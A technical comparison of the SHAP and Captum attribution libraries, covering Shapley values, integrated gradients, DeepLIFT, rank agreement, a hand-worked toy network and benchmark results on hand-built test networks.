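# SHAP and Captum compared: which models each can explain, what it costs, and when their rankings agree

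## What SHAP and Captum are and what their scores mean

SHAP and Captum are open-source Python libraries for feature attribution. Given a trained model and one of its predictions, either library can compute a score for each input feature that measures how much the feature contributed to the output. Developers use these scores, called attributions, to find out why a model made a mistake or whether it relies on something it should ignore. Some also show them to end users as reasons for an automated decision.

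SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from research at the University of Washington. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed scoring features by their Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. They also showed that six existing explanation methods share one mathematical form. Captum comes from Facebook AI, now Meta AI. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, presented it as a general attribution library for PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. Many of its methods rely on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes.

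SHAP and Captum both compute Shapley values and both offer gradient-based methods, although this history has led many people to think that SHAP computes Shapley values for any model and Captum computes gradients for neural networks. Two people who both report "SHAP values" for the same network may therefore have run different algorithms and got different numbers. The meaning of a score depends much more on the method and the comparison point that the user chose than on the package.

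### One prediction and three features

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area, building age and whether there is a garden. It predicts $290,000 for a large old house with a garden. How much of that is due to the garden?

The question can be answered only by comparison with a baseline, the reference input that stands for "feature absent". Here the baseline might be a small new house without a garden, which the model prices at $200,000. An attribution method divides the $90,000 difference between the two predictions among the features, for example +$70,000 for floor area, +$30,000 for the garden and −$10,000 for age. The sign of a score shows whether the feature raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the output relative to the baseline, and its size shows by how much.

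The three scores sum to exactly $90,000. This property, called completeness, means that the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output. Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy", and for the DeepLIFT method below it is called "summation-to-delta". A gap in the sum reveals a numerical error, but the check is weak because infinitely many three-way splits of $90,000 pass it.

The scores describe the model, not the housing market, so the garden's $30,000 does not estimate how much the owner would gain by planting one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, separates attribution from causal analysis because treating a score as the effect of a real-world intervention requires assumptions about how the data arose, and users rarely state them.

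Changing the baseline can change the scores completely. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, since each measures the change from a different baseline. For images the usual baseline is a black picture, though Kokhlikyan and colleagues also mention a white one or the average of the two. For text it is often a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. Many methods average over several baselines, called the background data, which are often a sample of the training data.

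A coalition is a subset of features that keep their values while the baseline's values replace the others, so {garden} stands for a small new house with a garden. This report measures computation in passes. A forward pass computes the model's output once, and a backward pass computes its gradients once for all inputs together. A model-agnostic method needs only forward passes and works on any function that returns a number. Gradient methods need both kinds of pass and a model with useful gradients. A decision tree has no useful gradients because its output is flat except where it jumps.

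### What the Shapley value averages

Suppose the invented model, working in thousands of dollars, starts from 200, adds 40 for the large floor area, subtracts 10 for age, and adds 60 for the garden only if the house is large.

The scores above come from switching the three features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, then averaging what each adds across all six possible orders. The garden adds 60 if floor area has already been switched and nothing if it hasn't. Floor area is switched before the garden in half of the orders, so the garden adds 30 on average. Floor area adds 40 when it is switched before the garden and 100 when it is switched after, for an average of 70. Age subtracts 10 in every order.

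A feature's Shapley value is this average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. With N the set of all d features, S a coalition that lacks feature i, and v(S) the model's output when only S is in place, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. The second is what i adds to the coalition S. The garden adds 60 to both {floor area}, which has weight 1/6, and {floor area, age}, which has weight 1/3, so the weighted contributions sum to 10 + 20 = 30. With d features there are 2ᵈ coalitions, more than a million for twenty features. The full sum is therefore long, and most of SHAP consists of shortcuts for computing it.

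Lundberg and Lee justify this average with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that assign one number to each present feature and add the numbers up, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the sum matches the model's output; a missing feature gets zero; and if the model changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition grows or stays the same, its attribution does not fall. They call the last property consistency.

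The theorem takes v as given, but much of the disagreement starts with how to define v. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output when only the features in S are known, so knowing the floor area also narrows down the likely number of rooms. Such conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so they offer a simplification that treats the features as independent and fills in absent ones from the background data, regardless of the values of the present ones. Sarpong and Commey call the two versions conditional and marginal (or interventional), and point out that they are equal only when the features are independent.

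Suppose a model uses only x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ throughout the data. The conditional version splits the credit equally between them, because knowing x₂ amounts to knowing x₁. The marginal version gives x₂ zero credit, which seems right for debugging the model, but it does so by running the model on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, and the data contain no such inputs. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in SHAP, uses the marginal version by default.

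### What Integrated Gradients averages

Captum's central method, integrated gradients, was designed to fix a defect in plain gradients, which can give no credit to an input that changes the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common building block of neural networks that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 as x goes on to 2. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so a score based on it gives x no credit, even though x is the only input.

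Integrated Gradients (IG) gathers gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients moves all the features together from baseline to input in small equal steps, averages the gradient for feature i over those steps, and multiplies the average by the change in feature i. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives x a score of 1, the full change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network in practice. Completeness holds exactly for the integral but only approximately for a finite number of steps. Captum can return the remaining gap, which it calls the convergence delta, and a user who finds it too large can raise the number of steps.

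In the house example, with each feature coded from 0 (baseline) to 1 (this house), the gradient for floor area rises from 40 to 100 along the line and averages 70, while the garden's rises from 0 to 60 and averages 30. These averages are the IG scores, and they equal the Shapley values. With the same single baseline, the two methods always agree for models that add up separate effects of their features, and for models that multiply features together as long as no feature appears more than once in a product. For a linear model, both give each feature its coefficient times its difference from the baseline.

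Integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values differ on other kinds of interaction. Sundararajan and colleagues take f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller of the two, so it alone changes the output, and IG scores x₁ at 1 and x₂ at 0. Shapley values instead change the features one at a time and average over both orders. In either order, the first change has no effect and the second raises the output to 1, so each feature scores 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. The difference matters for a ranking because IG ties x₂ with features the model does not use.

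Integrated gradients (IG) satisfies completeness but falls outside Lundberg and Lee's theorem because it can violate consistency. The baseline and the input are opposite corners of a box, and each corner of the box is a coalition in which every feature takes either its baseline value or its input value. Shapley values depend only on the model's output at the corners, while IG depends only on the model's behaviour along the diagonal from baseline to input. Two models can match at every corner and still differ in between. Consistency, applied in both directions, requires identical attributions for two such models, but IG can give them different ones.

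There are also arguments that IG is the only method that meets certain requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues require that a feature the function does not depend on get zero, that attributions add up when models are added, that completeness hold, and that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions (implementation invariance). They cite an earlier result that only methods that integrate gradients along some path meet all these requirements, and argue that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value in effect does, also meets the requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim, and provides four corrected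 versions, each of which singles out IG within a stated class of methods. Both libraries therefore rest on uniqueness theorems, which do not conflict because they start from different requirements.

Sundararajan and colleagues also suspected that Shapley values would produce artefacts in practice, because the corners mix parts of the input with parts of the baseline and may look like nothing in the training data. The concern is reasonable, but it also applies to the diagonal that integrated gradients uses, since a photograph faded halfway to black isn't typical either.

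### Five methods that stand between the two

Most users of SHAP or Captum run one of the following methods rather than either formula directly. Each method relates differently to the two averages.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression. It runs the model on a set of coalitions, filling in absent features from the background data, then fits a weighted linear function to the outputs, using 1 for each present feature and 0 for each absent one as inputs. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. LIME, an older method, does much the same with weights chosen by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values: a coalition of s features out of d gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one gets 70 times the weight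 of a coalition of five. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, so in practice the regression must match their outputs exactly, which ensures completeness. The coefficients are exact when the regression covers all coalitions. With only a sample, they are estimates, and two runs may rank features with similar scores differently.

Permutation sampling follows the definition more directly. It draws a random order, starts from the baseline, switches the features to their input values one by one and records each change in output, then repeats with new orders and averages the results. Within one order, the changes add up to the full difference in output between input and baseline, so completeness holds even with a single order. The average is unbiased, but Sarpong and Commey note that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes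 four times as many. Each order requires about one forward pass per feature. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, that is 10,000 passes per order, so users group pixels into regions first.

DeepLIFT works only on neural networks and needs no averaging. At each non-linear unit, it replaces the gradient with the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its input, both measured between the baseline and the actual input. It then multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers, as ordinary backpropagation does with gradients. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2 and x gets the correct total of 1 in a single backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule, which makes backpropagation valid for gradients, does not hold in general for these ratios. Two networks that compute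 the same function in different ways internally can therefore get different attributions. The ratio rule is called Rescale, and Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* list it as the only DeepLIFT rule the library supports, which excludes the alternative, RevealCancel.

DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT once for each baseline in the background data and averages the results. SHAP calls its version DeepExplainer and Captum calls its version DeepLiftShap. The method approximates Shapley values by treating the network as linear between the input and each baseline, which can introduce errors. For example, suppose f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a ratio of 1 and gives 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, because they average over the order in which the inputs are added, and x₂ lowers the output by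 1 when added second but by 0 when added first. DeepSHAP is exact for purely linear models, but this example contradicts Sarpong and Commey's description of it as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline. According to SHAP's project page, DeepExplainer also applies Shapley formulas to components such as maxima, softmax functions and products, whereas Captum's documentation describes a plain average of DeepLIFT runs.

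GradientSHAP (GradientExplainer in SHAP, GradientShap in Captum) is a randomised variant of IG. Each draw picks a baseline from the background data and a random point on the line between that baseline and the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between input and baseline. The score is the average over many draws. Captum also adds random noise to the input, which SHAP offers as an option called local smoothing. Both projects describe the result as an approximate Shapley value, assuming that the features are independent and that the model is linear between the baselines and the input. The second assumption matters because, without the noise, more draws bring the average closer to IG averaged over the baselines, which can differ from the Shapley value when the model is not linear. For min(x₁, x₂) in the example above, the method still attributes everything to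 x₁ and nothing to x₂, however many samples are drawn.

### How to compare two rankings

People mostly read attributions as a ranking, paying more attention to which features rank highest than to whether a score is 0.31 or 0.35. Rank agreement is how similarly two methods order the features, and two measures of it are common in the literature.

The Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σδ² / (d(d² − 1)), where d is the number of features and δ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The top-k overlap is the share of the top k features that the two rankings have in common.

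Rank correlation and top-k overlap can give different impressions. Suppose two methods rank five features, and the second method swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four features have moved by one place, so the correlation is still 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, and the top-2 overlap is complete. But the top-1 overlap is zero, because the methods disagree on the main reason for the prediction. The opposite can happen in an image with thousands of pixels, where most scores are close to zero and their order is largely noise. This lowers the correlation even when both methods highlight the same region. The results also depend on whether features are ranked by signed score or by size, since a strongly negative feature comes last in the first ranking and possibly first in the second.

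Attribution methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks, and Sarpong and Commey report that the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods used different baselines and different definitions of an absent feature, so the median is weak evidence of how closely any particular pair agrees.

Agreement is also no proof of quality, as two methods can share a flaw. Faithfulness is the separate question of how well attributions match what happens when someone actually changes the features. Captum has a metric for this called infidelity. It perturbs the input x by a random amount I, predicts the resulting change in output from the attributions Φ, and averages the squared error:

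infidelity = E[ (Iᵀ Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Lower infidelity is better. For methods such as IG, whose scores already include the distance from the baseline, I becomes a list of ones and zeros that marks which features changed. Another metric, maximum sensitivity, measures how much the attributions change when the input shifts slightly. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tried both metrics on six short movie-review sentences and reported an infidelity of 0.00 for all six, with maximum sensitivity between 0.02 and 0.05. The infidelity result is less impressive than it looks because the random perturbations were tiny (a normal distribution with parameter 0.03), and their effect is easy to predict when the output barely changes. Infidelity depends on the perturbations the user picks, much as an attribution depends on its baseline.

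### What each library contains

The following comparison draws on SHAP's project page and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), and on Captum's *API Reference* and Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*.

| Method | SHAP | Captum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values by enumeration | ExactExplainer | Shapley values over all permutations |
| Sampled Shapley values | PermutationExplainer, SamplingExplainer | ShapleyValueSampling |
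| KernelSHAP | KernelExplainer | KernelShap |
| DeepSHAP | DeepExplainer | DeepLiftShap |
| GradientSHAP | GradientExplainer | GradientShap |
| Fast exact Shapley values for tree ensembles | TreeExplainer, GPUTreeExplainer | none |
| Closed-form Shapley values for linear models | LinearExplainer | none |
| Shapley-type values over a hierarchy of feature groups | PartitionExplainer, CoalitionExplainer | none; the user can define one level of groups |
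| Pairwise interaction values for trees | TreeExplainer | none |
| Integrated Gradients | no separate class; GradientExplainer with one baseline comes close | IntegratedGradients |
| DeepLIFT with one reference | no separate class; DeepExplainer with one baseline comes close | DeepLift |
| Plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, GradCAM and relatives | none | one class for each |
| Ablation and occlusion (replace a feature or patch, record the change) | none | FeatureAblation, Occlusion |
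| Attribution for hidden layers and single neurons | GradientExplainer, for a chosen layer | layer and neuron versions of most gradient methods |
| Infidelity and maximum sensitivity | none | both |

Both libraries offer the methods in the first five rows, which include all the Shapley estimators that work on neural networks in general. SHAP alone offers fast methods for particular kinds of model, above all TreeExplainer for tree ensembles, and a large set of plots. Captum's distinctive methods are for examining the inside of the network. It also has tools beyond attribution that test a model for human-defined concepts, trace a prediction to influential training examples or search for small input changes that fool the model. Both libraries handle language models. SHAP accepts text pipelines from the Hugging Face transformers package, and Captum has dedicated classes, which Miglani, Yang and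 colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*.

Captum is also designed to handle large inputs. It splits a big job into chunks that fit in memory and can spread passes over several graphics processors. In Captum's founding paper, Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested this on the VGG19 image network with one 224 × 224 image. Going from one processor to eight cut the time for IG from 41.6 seconds to 15.1 and the time for feature ablation from 140.4 seconds to 22.0. The IG runs used 2,990 steps, about ten times the most that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so an ordinary user would wait less time for IG.

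### Frameworks and current versions

Which models SHAP can explain depends on the explainer. KernelExplainer takes any function that turns inputs into numbers. TreeExplainer has fast code for XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, scikit-learn and PySpark trees. GradientExplainer accepts TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch networks. DeepExplainer supports TensorFlow and Keras models that run on TensorFlow. The project page still describes its PyTorch support as preliminary. DeepExplainer needs a rule for each kind of network component, and an unusual network may contain one that has no rule yet. According to the release notes, contributors added PyTorch support for the SELU activation in May 2024, the identity layer in June 2025 and the flatten layer in October 2025.

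Captum is a PyTorch library, and its gradient methods need a differentiable PyTorch model. Its DeepLIFT classes, like DeepExplainer, cover only a fixed set of non-linearities. Its perturbation methods can also explain black-box models. Captum's comparison matrix lists ablation, occlusion and both forms of Shapley value as suitable for "any traditional or neural network model". In practice, a user can wrap a scikit-learn model, for example, in a function that takes and returns PyTorch tensors, but Captum lacks the shortcuts that make SHAP quick on trees.

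SHAP changes quickly. Version 0.52.0 came out on 28 May 2026 with rewritten native code. According to its release notes, the first release candidate of 0.53.0 removed Numba and llvmlite, two compiler packages that every installation previously required. The newest release on the Python Package Index is 0.54.1, dated 16 October 2026, with ready-built files for Python 3.12 to 3.15. Since version 0.45.0, released in March 2024, SHAP has returned one array instead of a list for models with several outputs, which can break code from older tutorials.

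The newest version of Captum, 0.9.0, requires Python 3.10 or later and PyTorch 2.3 or later. The maintainers retired Captum Insights, the interactive viewer introduced in the 2020 paper, after version 0.8.0, so tutorials that open it don't work with the current release. The latest version of SHAP requires Python 3.12 or later, so an environment with the latest versions of both libraries does too.

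## A three-input network explained by both libraries

The difference between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values is easiest to follow in a network small enough to compute by hand. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the README that accompanies the package, contains one. It has three inputs, a hidden layer of three ReLU units and two outputs. With its weights written out, the first output (output 0 in the code) is

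f(x) = 1 − 3·ReLU(−4x₁ − 3x₂ − 2x₃) − 2·ReLU(x₃ − x₁) − ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃)

If no input is negative, the first ReLU always returns zero and the last one passes its input through unchanged. That leaves

f(x) = 1 − 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 4x₃ − 2·ReLU(x₃ − x₁)

The features interact only in the last term. The README uses random inputs, but this example uses (0.8, 0.2, 0.9) because it gives rounder numbers. The output falls from 1 at the all-zero baseline to −5 at this input, so both methods divide −6 among the three features.

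### The two calculations

On the straight line from the baseline to the input, all three features grow in proportion, so x₃ − x₁ is positive from the first step and the interacting ReLU is active along the whole path. The gradient for feature 1 is 0, because the −2 from its own term cancels the +2 from the ReLU. The gradients for features 2 and 3 are −3 and −6. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline gives IG scores of 0, −0.6 and −5.4.

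The Shapley values need the output for all eight coalitions:

| Features in place | −2·ReLU(x₃ − x₁) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −1.8 | −4.4 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 1, 3 | −0.2 | −4.4 |
| 2, 3 | −1.8 | −5.0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.2 | −5.0 |

Feature 1 lowers the output by 1.6 if it is added before feature 3 and by nothing if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is −0.8. Feature 3 lowers the output by 5.4 if it is added before feature 1 and by 3.8 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is −4.6. Feature 2 does not interact with the other two and contributes −0.6 in every order.

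Both sets of scores sum to −6, so both pass a completeness check. When the features are ranked by the size of their scores, both methods put the same feature first, but IG puts feature 2 second and feature 1 last, while the Shapley values reverse those two. The Spearman correlation between the rankings is only 0.5.

The swap comes entirely from the unit ReLU(x₃ − x₁). When feature 3 is present without feature 1, this unit lowers the output by 1.8. Adding feature 1 restores 1.6 of that, which exactly offsets the 1.6 that feature 1 subtracts through its own term. IG reflects only this case, because x₃ exceeds x₁ everywhere on the line, and its scores equal those of a single order in which feature 3 comes before feature 1. The Shapley value also includes the orders in which feature 1 comes first, where nothing offsets the 1.6 it subtracts.

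IG scores also change abruptly near x₁ = x₃. Swapping the two values gives the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.8), for which the ReLU is off along the whole line. The IG score of feature 1 changes from 0 to −1.8, and that of feature 3 from −5.4 to −3.2. The Shapley values change much less, from −0.8 to −1.0 and from −4.6 to −4.0. A user who explained both inputs with IG might conclude that the network ignored feature 1 for the first input and used it for the second.

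### Either library can return either answer

With this single baseline, DeepSHAP returns the IG scores, despite being named after the Shapley value. The interacting unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 0.1, so DeepLIFT's ratio of output change to input change is 1, the same as the gradient. The ratios for the other two units also equal their gradients. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over baselines, and with only one baseline the result is 0, −0.6 and −5.4.

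In a network with a single hidden layer, IG and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule agree whatever numbers are chosen, because a unit's average gradient along the line from baseline to input is its change in output divided by its change in input. They can differ only when non-linear layers feed into one another. Sarpong and Commey note that the Rescale rule approaches IG as the distance between baseline and input shrinks. According to Captum's README, IG and DeepLIFT give identical scores for both of its example inputs, and DeepLIFT runs faster.

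Captum's DeepLiftShap class raises an error if given a single baseline, with a message to use DeepLift instead. Passing the zero baseline twice avoids the error and doesn't change the average. SHAP's DeepExplainer uses the same ratios for linear layers and ReLUs, although the two libraries' versions of DeepSHAP can differ on other networks.

| Result for this network | SHAP | Captum |
|---|---|---|
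| IG scores: 0, −0.6, −5.4 | DeepExplainer or GradientExplainer, with zeros as the only baseline and no smoothing | IntegratedGradients or DeepLift |
| Shapley values: −0.8, −0.6, −4.6 | ExactExplainer | Shapley values over all permutations |

In this example, computing the first row takes one forward and one backward pass, because the gradient is constant along the line. Computing the second row requires the eight outputs in the coalition table.

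Even with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's attributions depend on how the interacting unit is written. The unit can also be written as max(x₁, x₃) − x₁. Captum's mid-2026 source code has a separate rule for a maximum of two varying inputs, which a comment describes as the same split that SHAP's DeepExplainer uses. The rule averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders, which is the Shapley calculation for two features. A programmer who wrote the unit with PyTorch's maximum function would therefore get −0.8, −0.6 and −4.6 from DeepLIFT, and one who used a ReLU would get 0, −0.6 and −5.4. Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT because of this dependence on implementation, which occurs even in a network this small.

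### When the two quantities are equal

The multilinear extension, introduced by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, explains when IG and Shapley values coincide. Suppose each feature independently takes its input value with its own probability and otherwise stays at its baseline. The multilinear extension is the model's expected output as a function of these probabilities. It matches the model when all the probabilities are 0 or 1, and it is linear in each probability separately.

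The next step is to average the gradient for one feature as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1. At a common probability t, a particular coalition of s other features occurs with probability tˢ(1 − t)ᵈ⁻¹⁻ˢ. Averaged over t, this probability is s!(d − s − 1)!/d!, the weight in the Shapley formula. IG would therefore return the Shapley value if it were applied to the multilinear extension instead of the model itself.

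For the interacting term in the toy network, the extension is −1.8t₃ + 1.6t₁t₃, where t₁ and t₃ are the two probabilities. Its gradient for feature 1 rises steadily from 0 to 1.6 and averages 0.8. In the real network, the corresponding gradient is 1.6 throughout. This difference of 0.8 accounts for the whole gap between the two scores for feature 1.

If a model is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed, the extension is the model with its inputs rescaled, and IG equals the Shapley value. The two are still equal if the model also adds curved functions of single features, because both methods credit each function's full change to its feature.

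*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) works through these cases for models of tabular data at the bank Wells Fargo. It compares IG with Baseline Shapley, Sundararajan and Najmi's 2020 name for Shapley values in which absent features take the values of one fixed reference point. This is the version used for the toy network. The paper also traces IG to the Aumann–Shapley method, which extends the Shapley value to continuous quantities, so both methods derive from the Shapley value.

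They prove the agreement for additive models and simple products. A squared feature inside a product breaks it. With a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 1):

| Model | IG | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x₁²·x₂ | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

As with min(x₁, x₂), whichever feature changes second gets all the credit, so the Shapley value splits it evenly. IG gives the squared feature more because the output responds twice as strongly to a small percentage change in it. For other baselines, the formulas in Feng and colleagues imply that each feature's Shapley value and IG score for x₁²·x₂ differ by Δ₁²Δ₂/6, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the features' distances from the baseline. Halving both distances cuts the difference to an eighth.

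IG's attributions can therefore depend on how someone encodes a feature. Suppose a model values a square plot of land as its side length squared times the price per square metre. With a baseline of zeros, IG attributes two thirds of the prediction to the side length. If the model takes the area as its input instead, IG attributes half of the prediction to the area, although the plot and the prediction are the same. The Shapley value is half of the prediction in both cases, because the re-encoding doesn't change the output for any combination of baseline and actual inputs.

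Feng and colleagues single out max(x₁, x₂) because it arises naturally in ReLU networks. The toy network's interacting unit contains this function. With a zero baseline and positive inputs, IG assigns the whole maximum to the larger input, while the Shapley value assigns half of the smaller input's value to that input and the rest of the maximum to the larger input.

They also ran simulations in which networks learned a function from data. They fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 noisy samples from an additive function of five features, then explained 100 random points. The two methods agree exactly on the true function but disagreed somewhat on the fitted networks, a difference the researchers judged not substantial. They repeated the test with an eight-feature function containing x₁x₂, x₃x₄², a maximum and an absolute value. The methods already disagreed on this true function, and fitting a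 network did not make the differences much larger.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the differences are "not excessively big" and that the choice between methods can rest on convenience. They prefer Baseline Shapley because it also works on tree models. But they compared scores, not rankings, and in the toy network a difference of 0.8 in a total of 6 is enough to reorder two features. They also tested only functions with at most eight inputs, all statistically independent. Agreement on networks trained on real tabular data would need to be measured separately.

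### Sampling error in four draws

The README also shows how a randomised method can reorder features by chance. For its second example input, roughly (0.69, 0.07, 0.87), Captum prints these scores:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.0000 | −0.2219 | −5.1991 |
| DeepSHAP, ten baselines close to zero | −0.0047 | −0.2230 | −5.1926 |
| GradientSHAP, same baselines, four samples | −0.3916 | −0.2836 | −4.6851 |

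GradientSHAP reverses the order of the two smaller features relative to IG. The cause is the noise it adds to the inputs, not the baselines, which are almost zero. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.09, enough to sometimes push x₁ above x₃, which changes the gradient for feature 1 from 0 to −2. Feature 1's score of −0.39 is about what four draws would produce if x₁ exceeded x₃ in only one of them.

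The noise would reverse them in about 8% of draws, so with many samples feature 1's score would settle near −0.13. That is smaller in magnitude than feature 2's −0.22, so the ranking would match IG's again. The exact Shapley values for this input are about −0.69, −0.22 and −4.51, which happen to give the same order as the four-sample run. A user who compared the two rankings might wrongly conclude that the run was a good approximation. Using more samples or leaving out the noise would remove the problem, but switching libraries would not, because Captum's developers based GradientShap on the implementation by SHAP's primary author.

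### Hand-built networks as unit tests

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of small networks with known mechanisms. The researchers set the weights directly so that each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one function. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, a yes/no feature changes the weight of a continuous feature, and in a third it cancels the continuous feature. Others compute logical AND or OR, or have sharp kinks. Each network comes with synthetic data and, where possible, a formula for the expected attributions.

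They tested Captum's versions of the methods on 1,000 data points per network and repeated each experiment five times. They also trained ordinary networks, with three hidden layers of 100 units, on the same data. The table shows part of the results. The first four columns of numbers give the mean squared error against the expected attributions, and the last gives maximum sensitivity. Lower is better for both measures.

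| Method | Cancelling features, hand-built | Cancelling features, trained | Changing weights, hand-built | AND, hand-built | Sharp kinks, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 17.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 17.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 96.6 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
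| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 4.7 |

Nearly every method was exact on the weighted sum, but all of them had trouble with the cancelling features. In the hand-built network, a cancelling feature pushes the hidden unit's gradient to zero, so the gradient methods give zero to both features in the pair. Lee and colleagues give a medical example in which a normal temperature usually suggests low risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. If an explanation gives both facts zero, the doctor can't see that they conflict. Gradient methods did better on the trained networks, and the researchers suggest this may be because training spreads the conflict over several neurons.

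Shapley sampling did best on the hand-built version, but the expected attributions there were chosen as if the continuous feature always came first. That feature gets its full effect and the cancelling feature gets the full reversal, for example +1 and −1. Exact Shapley values would be +1/2 and −1/2, which also show the conflict but are scored as partly wrong.

The same choice affects the network with changing weights, where the expected answer gives all the credit to the continuous feature and none to the yes/no feature that sets its weight. Exact Shapley values would divide the effect of the weight change between the two features, so Shapley sampling could not have reached zero error with any number of samples. IG's perfect score there shows only that its answer matches the benchmark's convention.

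KernelSHAP's errors likely come from sampling too few coalitions, which a user can fix by raising the number. Lee and colleagues attribute them to its use of a linear model to approximate a non-linear one, but that can't be the full explanation, because the regression is exact even for non-linear models once it covers all coalitions. Exact Shapley values split the credit for AND equally among the features responsible, as the expected answer does. Shapley sampling estimates the same values as KernelSHAP, yet its error on the AND network was 0.010, compared with KernelSHAP's 0.355.

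The last column is consistent with the jump in the toy network. A small change in the input can switch a ReLU on or off along the whole line and change the IG scores abruptly. Shapley sampling was much more stable on the trained networks with sharp kinks.

The benchmark also includes a language model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned to give one fixed reply whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". On the version that did so most reliably, they measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. Removing one token at a time scored 1.000, Shapley sampling 0.669, KernelSHAP 0.135 and IG 0.040. IG may have scored low partly because points on the line between two words don't correspond to any word. Shapley sampling took roughly ten times as long as the other methods, so they ran it on 100 prompts instead of 1,000.

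### The softmax error in Captum's DeepLIFT

One of the hand-built networks revealed an error in Captum. The network ends in a softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw scores (logits) into probabilities. Some of its features raise every logit by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so their attributions should be zero. IG and Shapley sampling gave them zero, but DeepLIFT had a mean squared error of 62.9, with a standard deviation of 80.5 over the five runs.

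Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step. The original DeepLIFT paper suggests explaining the logits and then normalising the contributions, so that a feature that adds equally to all classes counts towards none of them. Captum normalised the contributions when explaining softmax outputs but not when explaining logits. When they explained the logits and normalised the contributions, the error fell to zero.

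Captum had removed the misplaced step from its source code by the mid-2026 version, but older installations may still contain it. The corrected code has no option to normalise logits, and a softmax layer can still give credit to irrelevant features. For the class being explained, the code divides the change in probability by the change in that class's own logit, without using the other logits.

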